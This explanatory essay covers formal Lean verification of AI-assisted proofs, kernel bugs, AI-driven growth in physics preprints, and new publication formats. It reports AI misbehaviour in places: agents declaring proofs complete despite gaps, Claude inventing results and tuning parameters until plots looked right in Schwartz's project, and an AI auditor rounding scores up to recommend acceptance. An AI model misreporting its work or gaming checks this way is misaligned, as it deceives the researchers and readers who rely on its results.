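Authors can also leave gaps in a proof by typing "sorry" in place of a missing step, which lets the file run without errors. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes announce that a proof is complete when it still contains such gaps. A careful reader therefore uses Lean to list every assumption the theorem depends on.

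The rules of addition in step 3 come from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Anyone can build on these theorems without proving them again, so Lean gets easier to use as the library grows (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026).

Until recently, formal proofs took far too much work to replace refereeing. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. The referees were reportedly "99% certain" in the end but could not check all the computations. Hales therefore organised a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and was finished in 2014. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI and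 Lean to verify ordinary research papers, and gives instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) counts 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The only prose released with it was a four-page note that did not contain the proof. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to post them.

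Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The next day's joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts had already vetted |
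| Does the code compile, or run through Lean without errors? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed that it does |
| Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them. Rubinstein published the scripts and a dated log so that others could repeat the check, whereas journal referees' reports are usually confidential and readers can't rerun them.

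Only the first question needed human judgement, and people had settled it well before the proof existed. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have some value everywhere. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and a colleague noticed a danger in an early version of the formal statement. If the value Lean assigned at 1 had happened to be zero, that alone would have made the hypothesis false. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1 anyway. Their account of the formal statement, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), went through an ordinary journal.

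Settling the statement in advance also helps answer a later objection. J. L. Nielsen argued that the proof was invalid because some definitions in the code were trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) audits the code in response. Such definitions are odd, but they can't make a false theorem pass, because the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernel checks every step leading to it.

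On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines of code, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's check of the shorter edition finished the next day, and all six kernels accepted it.

Fukui contrasts this with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. A journal published the proof in 2021 after refereeing, but most mathematicians still don't accept it because two specialists had reported a serious gap. For these two proofs, a Lean check was much better evidence of correctness than journal publication.

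### How readers began to understand the proof

The certification did not explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge admitted not having yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked this result as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day. Tao expected digestion to take some time, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask a human author for help.

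Readers started with Alpöge's short note, which names the older argument that inspired the proof. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, both written with the help of three AI systems. The guide covers only the zeta function and reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. It also lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed an open collaboration to write a complete, readable proof.

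Ordinary papers therefore mattered before and after the formal proof. The argument draws on decades of published number theory, and people are now trying to turn it back into prose. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem likewise followed a written exposition from 1995, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). AI might someday learn enough mathematics from Lean libraries alone, but these proofs relied on papers that people had written for one another.

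A second claimed proof of the generalised hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. It was a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, and a specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, the mathematician who posted it reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. A prose proof is easier to start reading than a computer-checked one, but a reader may spend months on it without learning whether it is right.

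### Blueprints and other links between prose and code

A blueprint is a readable plan of a proof, with each definition and lemma (a smaller result used along the way) linked to the matching Lean code. It also records which lemmas depend on which others, so volunteers can see what still needs proving and work on one part without understanding the rest. The mathematician Patrick Massot developed the format. In November 2023 Tao and collaborators used a blueprint to formalise a new result in combinatorics within weeks after it appeared.

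Blueprints also help to expose gaps in the written argument. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes formalising a theorem behind a major result on quantum computing. The project used its blueprint to measure progress, and left 25 notes on gaps and a history of the statements it had to repair. A journal article normally leaves out that history, although it could save the next reader a lot of time.

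Joining prose to code doesn't guarantee that they match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it corrected the mistake and Lean accepted the result, but the written proof was still wrong.

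Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They say only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's written argument, not that the paper is wrong. A journal that publishes both should therefore still ask a referee to read the prose. The referee can concentrate on whether it explains the proof, since the Lean code already establishes the theorem.

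### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using its ideas elsewhere. They wrote that long mechanical proofs that a computer program works correctly never go through this process and so can't earn the same trust. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton extend the argument to OpenAI's October manuscripts, which they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". They make three objections, about specification, regress and utility.

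The objection about specification is that a formal statement may not match what mathematicians meant. The example given is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and mathematicians took about a century to define the solids for which the formula holds. An AI that gets a definition slightly wrong could produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

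Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library that is already larger than Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

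More software can't remove the need for judgement altogether. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains that a computer can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, so someone must eventually decide whether one of them means what mathematicians intended. This is usually far less work than refereeing the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to agree on one statement and the definitions behind it, not read 17 million lines. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that "formal provers will always report *FAILED*" for truly interesting theorems, but the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis have already disproved this.

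The regress objection is that a proof checker must itself be checked. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and so did an independent checker, nanoda. DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that the two programs shared, but *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports two unrelated bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but Kumar's proof had passed a week-old version. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after the bug was reported to them.

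Leonardo de Moura created Lean, so he has an interest in defending it. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more sceptical and says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several further bugs in Lean's kernel, all of which the independent checker nanoda caught. Lean's reference manual records another bug, which led to a false proof that both programs accepted.

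Running two checkers therefore helps but is not enough. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the four extra kernels that now come with Lean. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that their checking method is sound, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Some circularity remains, because the official kernel checked the soundness proof for con-leche. But a false proof would now have to get past several programs written in different languages. Both versions of the Riemann proof passed con-leche and con-ron. Human readers have no comparable protection against false proofs. Fukui recalls that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after publication. The error had gone unnoticed because readers trusted him and did not check the details.

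DeMillo and Lipton make a stronger point when they ask what use an unreadable proof is. It tells mathematicians that a theorem is true but gives them no technique to apply elsewhere. Still, knowing that a theorem is true is worth more than they allow. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation, and even an unreadable proof of that assumption makes them unconditional. They reply that such theorems were valuable anyway. That is true of the ideas in them, but people who want to rely on the conclusions gain a great deal from certainty.

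Mathematicians still need the social process they describe in order to understand a proof. With Lean, checking came first, so mathematicians could start studying the Riemann proof already knowing that it worked. They could also shorten the code and check at each stage that it still proved the same theorem. The activity of those first days suggests that people are willing to explain an unreadable proof, at least when it is famous.

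DeMillo and Lipton suggest that an AI company choose one theorem, submit an abstract to an American Mathematical Society meeting and send someone to answer questions. This is a good way to find out whether anyone understands a result, but it is a poor test of correctness because the society accepts all reasonable abstracts and an audience can't check a long proof during a talk.

### What formal proof can take over

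Formal proof can take over most of validation in pure mathematics and much of theoretical computer science, if people agree on the statement and its definitions. It is most practical in subjects whose basic objects are already in Mathlib. Merely stating the Hodge conjecture, an important problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of new code in one proposed formalization. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that formal proofs in computational complexity are much longer than the written ones, which would explain why there are still few of them. AI is making long formal proofs easier to write, but large ones still take a lot of computing power to check. Buzzard needed a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

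Journals could check proofs in Lean before they look for referees. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a sixty-page paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to search for an error and suggested formalising the argument with AI. The formalisation revealed a claim that the paper had never proved. Fukui had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but needed to show that they never take square values. These conditions differ. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but it equals 1, a square, when *t* is 0. Fukui learned of this specific gap without a referee having to read all sixty pages.

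Lean helps much less with the other functions. A website or repository still has to distribute the code and record its date. The kernel can filter out false theorems but can't distinguish a dull theorem from a great one. People still decide whose proofs to check, and Fukui points out that the Riemann case doesn't show whether dozens of people would have checked an unknown author's proof overnight.

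Formal recognition of mathematical results has hardly changed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", such as the one now needed for Alpöge's proof, comparable to the credit given for solving open problems. Journals could publish those explanations and leave most of the checking to Lean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) want the formal library to grow carefully, and warn that formalising everything as fast as possible could do "lasting damage".

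## Physics: more papers and no proof checker

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions. A physicist also has to know whether the assumptions describe anything real. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum assumes a small swing. If the pendulum swings 20 degrees to each side, the true period is less than 1% longer than the formula gives, but at 90 degrees it is 18% longer. A proof checker would accept the derivation in either case because the algebra is the same.

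Most theoretical papers make several approximations like this, often in problems where nobody has an exact answer to compare with. A referee has to judge which effects the authors could safely ignore. An experimental paper depends on apparatus the referee will probably never see.

A strict checker might also reject valuable papers. Steinn Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that in theoretical physics, being interesting may matter more than being correct. He said many breakthrough papers set out a concept but had flaws, and those that survived had their flaws fixed.

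### Submissions in high-energy theory

In February 2026 Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and long-standing critic of string theory, counted the papers in hep-th, arXiv's section for high-energy theory. His blog post, *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), reported 634 papers for December 2022 and 1,192 for December 2025. The increase looked like the surge in AI-written papers he had expected.

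A reader, Jerry Ling, then found a mistake in the method. By default, arXiv's search dates a paper by its latest version, so a 2020 paper revised in December 2025 counts as a December 2025 paper. Woit recounted by original date and corrected the post. *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* (Chang, 2026) repeated the searches with an AI agent and also found that the doubling largely went away.

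| December | By latest version | By original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 634 | 800 |
| 2023 | 684 | 811 |
| 2024 | 780 | 815 |
| 2025 | 1,192 | 855 |

On the corrected figures, December submissions rose 7% in three years. January's rose 13% between 2025 and 2026, from 544 to 617.

The false surge can appear even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose 250 papers appear every month and authors revise each one once, six months later. For an older month, a search by date of latest version finds 250 papers, all of them revisions, because the papers first posted that month now carry a later date. For each of the last six months it finds 500, because it counts both the revisions and the new papers not yet revised. Fowlie (2026) simulated a random version of this and got a surge much like the one in the arXiv data. The AI-generated analysis of that data had given a plausible but unnecessary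 explanation for the extra revisions, that authors were using AI tools.

Cross-listed papers, which belong mainly to another section but also appear in hep-th, are a smaller problem. arXiv's listing, *Authors and titles for September 2025*, has 767 entries, including cross-lists. Woit's corrected figure for December is not much higher, so his search probably included them too. Cross-lists raise the total every year, so they can't explain a sudden jump.

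The growth came a few months after the false alarm. In *HEP-TH and AI*, Woit counted by original date again, but without cross-lists, and found that submissions in the summer of 2026 were about a third higher than in earlier years. In August they were 49% higher than a year before, a pace that would double them in about 21 months. arXiv as a whole received a record 42,152 submissions in October despite its new limit on authors, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

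Woit looked quickly through August's papers and saw no sign that they were getting better or more interesting, "rather the opposite". The physicist Kevin Zhou, commenting on the February post, had kept a folder of poor AI-generated papers in one small part of particle physics. During 2025 they went from one a month to one a week. Their explanations of why the new idea mattered grew more coherent, but the middle sections, which should have justified the idea, lacked logic. Zhou also knew senior physicists who had stopped reading arXiv, and he expected people to turn to private channels and conversations at the coffee machine. That would favor people with well-connected colleagues and bring back some of the inequality of the mailed preprints that arXiv replaced.

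### Two papers produced largely by AI

Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, describes in *Vibe physics* (2026), published on Anthropic's website, how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a whole research project, a calculation about the strong nuclear force. He gave it only text prompts and never touched a file himself. The resulting physics paper took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts.

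By the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft, according to Claw Times. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had made up results and had adjusted parameters until the plots looked right instead of looking for the errors. He had Claude correct these problems until it could find no more when asked, but a plot with uncertainty bands that looked great turned out to be mostly fake.

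Schwartz considers the finished paper rigorous and important, and says his own expertise was essential for judging whether Claude's work was accurate. Anyone with a subscription can work at the same speed, whether or not they can supervise Claude, and someone without his expertise could have posted the draft from day three.

In 2025, the physicist Steve Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* based on an idea from GPT-5. He asked whether quantum field theory could be made nonlinear without breaking special relativity. Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the sum of two possible states is another possible state. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, criticised the paper in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). At first he had no reason to doubt the mathematics, but Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski had already shown in 1990 that nonlinear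 changes to quantum mechanics allow signals faster than light. On a closer look, Oppenheim decided that the AI's approach was also wrong, and posted a manuscript on arXiv explaining why.

The journal's referees had let this through. Software that checked the algebra would have too, because the problem was with what the calculation was supposed to show.

Colleagues also argued about disclosure. A commenter on Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* was surprised that the main paper's acknowledgments mentioned only peripheral help from the model, while Hsu explained its role in a separate paper. Some people thought he should have listed the model as a co-author. The journal's publisher, Elsevier, doesn't allow that, but it requires authors to declare when they use AI to prepare a manuscript. Woit doubted that the episode would make referees any better at telling worthless papers from good ones.

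A journal's approval can also help a weak paper onto arXiv. Another of Woit's commenters explained that arXiv will reconsider a paper it has rejected if a reputable journal publishes it, which gives authors a reason to try journals first. Woit suspected that one paper, which appeared in *Nuclear Physics B* before it reached arXiv, had taken this route. His evidence was thin. An online detector rated two paragraphs as probably AI-written, but many physicists use AI to fix their grammar. But if he is right about the route, some published articles may now be less reliable than preprints.

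### Results that physicists can check

Some physics calculations have good independent checks. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had calculated a scattering amplitude, which gives the probabilities of different outcomes when particles collide, to nine "loops" in a simplified theory. Each loop adds a finer correction and makes the calculation much harder. Woit recounts in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that a physicist who writes about the field had said an AI would have to do this to impress him. The computing cost $1,000 to $2,000. Lance Dixon, an expert on these amplitudes, was able to validate the answer with techniques he already had. Claude apparently used known methods, so the work gave other physicists a result but didn't teach them a new way to calculate.

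Lean can help too, but it leaves much open, even in the largest physics result to come with a Lean proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced proofs that several quantum field theories exist mathematically, including quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong force) and a "unified completion of the Standard Model". It gave the 1,147-page text to a small group of physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The group published the Lean code for one part, pure Yang–Mills theory, but kept the text secret for about a month, until other theorists' complaints made them release it.

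In assessing that part, the group mainly checked that the code matched the written claims. Woit's objections in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* are about what the claims mean. The "completion" contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. The material on the strong force doesn't derive the particles physicists would want, such as protons. OpenAI also said it had proved the existence part of a million-dollar prize problem, but the official problem description specifically excludes this weak sense of existence. Woit is openly hostile to OpenAI and calls the announcement a publicity stunt, but anyone can check these objections against the text. Rerunning the Lean code would not have revealed them.

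The episode also made some physicists more guarded. Woit reports that an October workshop on AI and physics held sessions for academics only, because many participants feared that AI companies would take their ideas and develop them with models nobody else could use. People with that worry may wait longer to post preprints.

### Publishing the agent

In *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026), Xiao-Liang Qi, a theorist at Stanford, argues that a physics paper leaves out most of the know-how behind its results, such as which attempts failed, how to debug the code, and how to tell whether an unexpected result is an error or a discovery. New students have to rebuild this know-how, usually by working beside someone who already has it. Qi argues that an AI agent that has taken part in a project as a real collaborator holds some of it, so researchers could "publish the agent itself".

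A reader would receive a fixed document to cite and an agent to question. The reader could ask why the authors chose a certain approximation, what alternatives they considered, and how the conclusion would change under a different assumption. The agent could explain the work differently to a student and a specialist, rerun standard analyses, or help extend the project. Authors might even let the agents for two papers compare their work and suggest a joint paper. Qi hopes such a system would also give credit for software and datasets, which fit badly into papers.

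It is less clear what a researcher would hand over. In Schwartz's project, Claude kept its notes in text files, with a summary for each stage and a detailed file for each task. Schwartz could publish those files but not Claude itself, which belongs to Anthropic.

Companies also replace their models quickly. Schwartz's paper used Claude Opus 4.5, and by early November the physicist Edward Witten was crediting Claude Opus 5.5 with technical help on another paper. If a company withdraws a model, every agent built on it stops working, and the same notes attached to a newer model may produce different answers. Researchers could use a model that anyone can download, but somebody would have to keep it running for decades, whereas people can still read a paper from 1991 without running the software its authors used.

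Reproducibility is a problem even while the model is available, because a model can answer the same question differently on two days. A reader can't cite an answer unless someone saves it. Qi accepts that the core content has to stay stable enough to cite and criticise. The agent's explanations may also be wrong. When asked why it took a step, a language model will give a plausible reason, but only the log can show whether it was the real one. Schwartz relied mostly on his own know-how to save a paper whose early draft contained invented results. An agent published with that draft would probably have defended those results.

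Rerunning the nine-loop calculation would cost $1,000 to $2,000 each time, or $100,000 to $200,000 if a hundred readers did it. By comparison, arXiv spends less than $30 per paper. Answering ordinary questions would cost far less than a rerun, but somebody would have to keep paying for as long as the paper had readers.

Authors are also responsible for what is in their papers, but a published agent would keep making statements no author had seen. The simplest rule would be to hold authors responsible only for the fixed document and treat anything the agent adds as unrefereed commentary.

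In September, Woit made a much easier suggestion, that anyone who uses agents should publish a detailed account of how they used them, including the models and prompts. He was writing about mathematics, but took the idea from experimental science, where authors have to describe their apparatus. A preprint by the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, then a visitor at OpenAI, partly does this. Craig states in it that he proposed the strategy and GPT-6 Astra led the proof, and he specifies which kinds of text each of them wrote. If the notes and logs were published too, readers would have much of the know-how Qi wants to save, in files that don't depend on a company keeping a model available.

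### Open data and analysis code

Experimental physicists already publish data and code as well as papers. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, opened a public data portal in 2014. In 2020 the main experiments at its Large Hadron Collider agreed to start releasing data for research about five years after collecting them. The portal includes software and worked examples, because outsiders could do little with the data alone. HEPData, a separate repository, stores the numbers behind published plots. LIGO, which detects gravitational waves, releases its recordings along with code for analysing them.

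These let an outsider or an AI agent repeat much of an analysis, but they can't show whether the detector worked properly. For that, physicists rely on a second instrument. CERN's two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, found the Higgs boson separately in 2012. Large collaborations also review their own papers before submitting them. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) about several cases in which a member had skipped this review, or a stranger had added a collaboration to a paper without telling it. Because a language model can't build a detector, mass AI writing threatens experimental work less than it threatens theory.

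Public data make it easier to mass-produce analyses. Zhou complained about papers "applying technique X to dataset Y yet again", and an agent could produce such papers overnight. That would make unreported failed attempts a bigger problem. Particle physicists usually speak of "evidence" for a new effect when a result reaches three sigma, which chance alone produces about once in 740 searches. If agents ran 10,000 independent searches on public data, 13 or 14 would reach that level even if there were no new effects.

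## Tests of formats proposed to replace the static paper

Publishing notes, code and logs with a paper helps other researchers only if they can find what they need in them. Between February and June 2026, four groups proposed formats that would make research easier for people and AI agents to search, check and reuse. One group would replace the paper with a structured record, while the other three would keep the paper and add to it. Each group tested its own format, and AI agents did nearly all the reading in these tests.

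### One small study in two formats

In an invented study, researchers test whether text messages reduce missed appointments at a dental clinic. They assign half of 400 patients to get a text the day before their appointment. Of the 200 patients without a text, 40 miss their appointment, and of the 200 assigned to get one, 24 do. But the clinic has wrong phone numbers for 20 patients in the text group, and 10 of those 20 miss their appointment. The researchers leave these 20 out, so they report that texts cut missed appointments from 20% to about 8% (14 of 180). In an earlier trial, texts sent a week ahead had made no difference.

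| | PDF | Structured record |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | A sentence and a chart | A claim linked to the data and to the script that produced the number |
| Patients with wrong numbers | A line saying that the study excluded patients the clinic could not reach | One row for each patient, including these 20 |
| Texts sent a week ahead | Usually missing | An entry for a failed attempt, with its numbers |
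| Why texts work | Two paragraphs arguing that patients forget, and weighing other explanations | A short claim that patients forget |
| A receptionist who began phoning patients halfway through | Missing unless somebody noticed | Missing unless somebody noticed |

With the structured record, an agent can put the 20 patients back and find that 24 of 200, or 12%, missed their appointments. Texts still reduce missed appointments, but by 8 percentage points instead of 12. The agent can also advise another clinic against sending texts a week ahead. A careful paper would include both facts, and a good referee would ask about the exclusions, but the record makes them harder to leave out.

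The PDF is better for explaining how evidence supports a claim. For example, the researchers might argue that patients forget their appointments, since text reminders helped most with those booked months ahead. A structured record can store the claim and that result, but readers have to work out the connection themselves unless somebody writes down the reasoning.

### Agent-Native Research Artifacts

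Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose making a folder of linked files the main publication. They call it an Agent-Native Research Artifact, and it has four parts:

- the scientific logic, which gives each claim, the result that would refute it and the experiment behind it
- the code, with its settings and the reasons for them
- a tree of everything the researchers tried, including dead ends and why they failed
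- the raw results

An agent reads a short index first and opens only the files it needs. If a person wants a paper, software writes one from the folder.

The team has some evidence that PDFs leave out too much for an agent. Experts listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and by the team's count the PDFs fully specified only 45.4% of them. Papers also rarely describe failures. In 24,008 logged attempts by AI agents at research tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost, and an agent that can't see those failures may repeat them.

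At the end of each session with a coding agent, a program goes through the conversation and files the decisions, experiments and dead ends in the folder, so researchers would not have to write it by hand. The program records who had each idea and labels an AI's suggestion as such until the researcher confirms it. Another program converts existing papers, but it can't restore what they left out.

To test the format, Liu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents questions about the 23 papers and about seven research tasks that had never led to a paper. Some agents read the structured record, and others read the PDF and any available code. For the seven tasks, a language model wrote a paper for the second group to read. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers.

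| Questions | Number | Structured record | PDF and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers: answers found in the PDF | 230 | 96.7% | 89.8% |
| Published papers: settings and other details | 115 | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| Tasks without a paper: methods and results | 70 | 92.1% | 51.4% |
| Tasks without a paper: failed attempts | 35 | 81.4% | 15.7% |
| All questions | 450 | 93.7% | 72.4% |

The overall lead of 21 points is misleading because the team built the records partly from the experts' lists and logs of failed runs, which the other agents never saw. An agent without the logs could hardly answer questions about the failures. The fairest comparison is the top row, where the lead is only 7 points.

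Agents then tried to reproduce results from 15 of the papers. Those given the record met 64.4% of the requirements, weighted by difficulty, and those given the PDF and code met 57.4%. This result has the same problem, because the records included the experts' lists and the judge marked the work against similar requirements. The agents given the record may therefore have had something close to the marking scheme.

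In the last test, agents had eight hours and up to $50 to improve on a known solution to each of five tasks. On all five, agents with a record of earlier failures made a useful start sooner than agents with an ordinary paper. On one task, the agent with the record took 9 minutes to settle on an approach that the other agent noticed only after more than six hours. But on two tasks the agent with the ordinary paper finished ahead, once by using a trick that was not in the record. An older, weaker model did better with the record on those two tasks. A list of past attempts apparently saves time but can discourage a capable agent from looking beyond it.

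The structure makes some errors easy to catch. The team planted 115 errors in the records, and an AI auditor found 95, including all 23 claims that cited a nonexistent experiment. Broken links like these are much easier to spot than subtle mistakes in a method. The auditor was less reliable at grading. In 17 of 23 cases, it rounded its overall score up just enough to recommend acceptance.

### Knows

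*Knows* (Yu and Wang, 2026) proposes a format that requires much less work from authors. An author submits the usual PDF with a small text file that lists the paper's claims, methods, assumptions and limitations. The file links each claim to its evidence and to any other claims it depends on. It can also include separate ratings of how strongly the author asserts a claim and how faithfully the file represents the paper. Software drafts the file, and Yu and Wang estimate that finishing it takes an author about 15 minutes for a typical conference paper. An agent reads the file first and opens the PDF only if it needs more information.

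They tested six models on 140 questions about 20 classic papers and books in 14 disciplines.

| Model | Correct from the PDF | Correct from the Knows file |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.8 billion parameters | 19% | 47% |
| Qwen, 2 billion parameters | 25% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 51% | 61% |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 54% | 54% |
| MiMO-V2-Flash | 76% | 66% |
| MiMO-V2-Pro | 85% | 71% |

The two smallest models gained most because they could barely process long PDFs. The best model scored 14 points lower with the file, although it had 86% less text to read. These results may overstate the format's benefits, because the same AI model wrote both the files and the questions. As models improve, the main advantage of such a file will probably be its lower cost.

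Most of that advantage seems to come from a good summary. In a further test on 15 of the papers, four models averaged 59% with the PDF and 59% with the full file. Removing the links between claims and evidence lowered the score by one point. With a bare list of statements, which had 93% less text than the PDF, the models scored 52%. For answering questions, a longer and plainer abstract might work nearly as well.

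The links could be more useful to referees, who can attach an objection to a particular claim. AI referees that read the file did this for 64% to 91% of the weaknesses they found, while those that read the PDF never did. But Yu and Wang acknowledge that only those given the file were told to cite claims by number.

A correctly structured file can also be wrong. When Yu and Wang deleted a limitation from each of 15 files, their checking program caught every deletion because each one broke a link. The program missed all 10 wrong numbers and all 8 inflated confidence ratings they planted. A file with the false claim that text messages cut the clinic's missed appointments to 2% would pass every check.

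### The Agentic Publication Protocol

*Agentic Publication Protocol* (Lu and Qi, 2026) turns Qi's idea of publishing an agent with each paper into a set of files. The author releases a public repository containing the manuscript, a licence, a guide for people, a file of instructions for agents, and any code and data from the study. The instructions cover the paper's findings, which files to trust, how to reproduce the figures and where the work is weak. Readers supply their own agent, so the paper doesn't depend on one company's model.

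The manuscript remains the authoritative account. Each approved release comes with a small file that identifies its exact version, so readers can tell whether anything has changed. Optional software can also summarise useful decisions and dead ends from the author's past conversations with AI. The author has to screen the summary, because the conversations may contain passwords, private notes or unchecked claims.

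Lu and Qi tested the protocol on 11 quantum physics papers. AI agents, all running on the same OpenAI model, played the author, the reader and the judge. The judge compared answers from an agent using the new repository with answers from an ordinary agent that had the original paper and its source files. This baseline was much tougher than the one for Agent-Native Research Artifacts, and the repository agent's lead was correspondingly small, with an average score of 9.25 out of 10 against 8.50. On accuracy alone, the averages were 8.9 and 8.7. The repository agent did better mainly at pointing to the right files and stating what the evidence couldn't show.

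Even this lead is probably too high, because the researchers used six of the papers to improve the instructions, revising them until their agent clearly beat the ordinary one on most examples. Its lead averages 0.92 points on those six papers but only 0.55 on the other five. Lu and Qi accept that the margin is small and that AI judges may be biased.

### OpenEval and claim graphs

OpenEval works on existing papers, so authors submit nothing extra. Lior Pachter of the California Institute of Technology developed it with Sina Booeshaghi and Laura Luebbert, and they describe it in *Science should be machine-readable*, a preprint from February. A language model extracts the claims from a paper, groups them into results, and rates each result as supported, unsupported or uncertain. Pachter's group thinks authors should eventually publish their results in machine-readable form.

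The group tested OpenEval on papers from *eLife*, a life-science journal that publishes its referees' reports. The sample contained 2,487 recent papers with their reports and 13,600 older papers, according to a summary by Stougiannou (2026), also titled *Science should be machine-readable*. It yielded nearly two million claims, or about 120 a paper. In *The next unit of science*, Requarth (2026) reports that OpenEval assessed 93% of the claims in a manuscript, while human referees assessed 68% on average. OpenEval and the referees agreed 81% of the time.

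The wider coverage is an advantage, since two or three busy referees will not work through 120 claims. The agreement is harder to interpret, because much of it could arise by chance. If two referees each marked 90% of claims as supported at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Unsupported claims were rare in the *eLife* papers, as a commenter from the biology company Arcadia Science noted under *Science should be machine-readable*. A better test would measure how often OpenEval and the referees object to the same claims. The commenter was also wary of judging papers claim by claim, because authors often word their claims to please editors, and suggested that software should work out which claims the data support.

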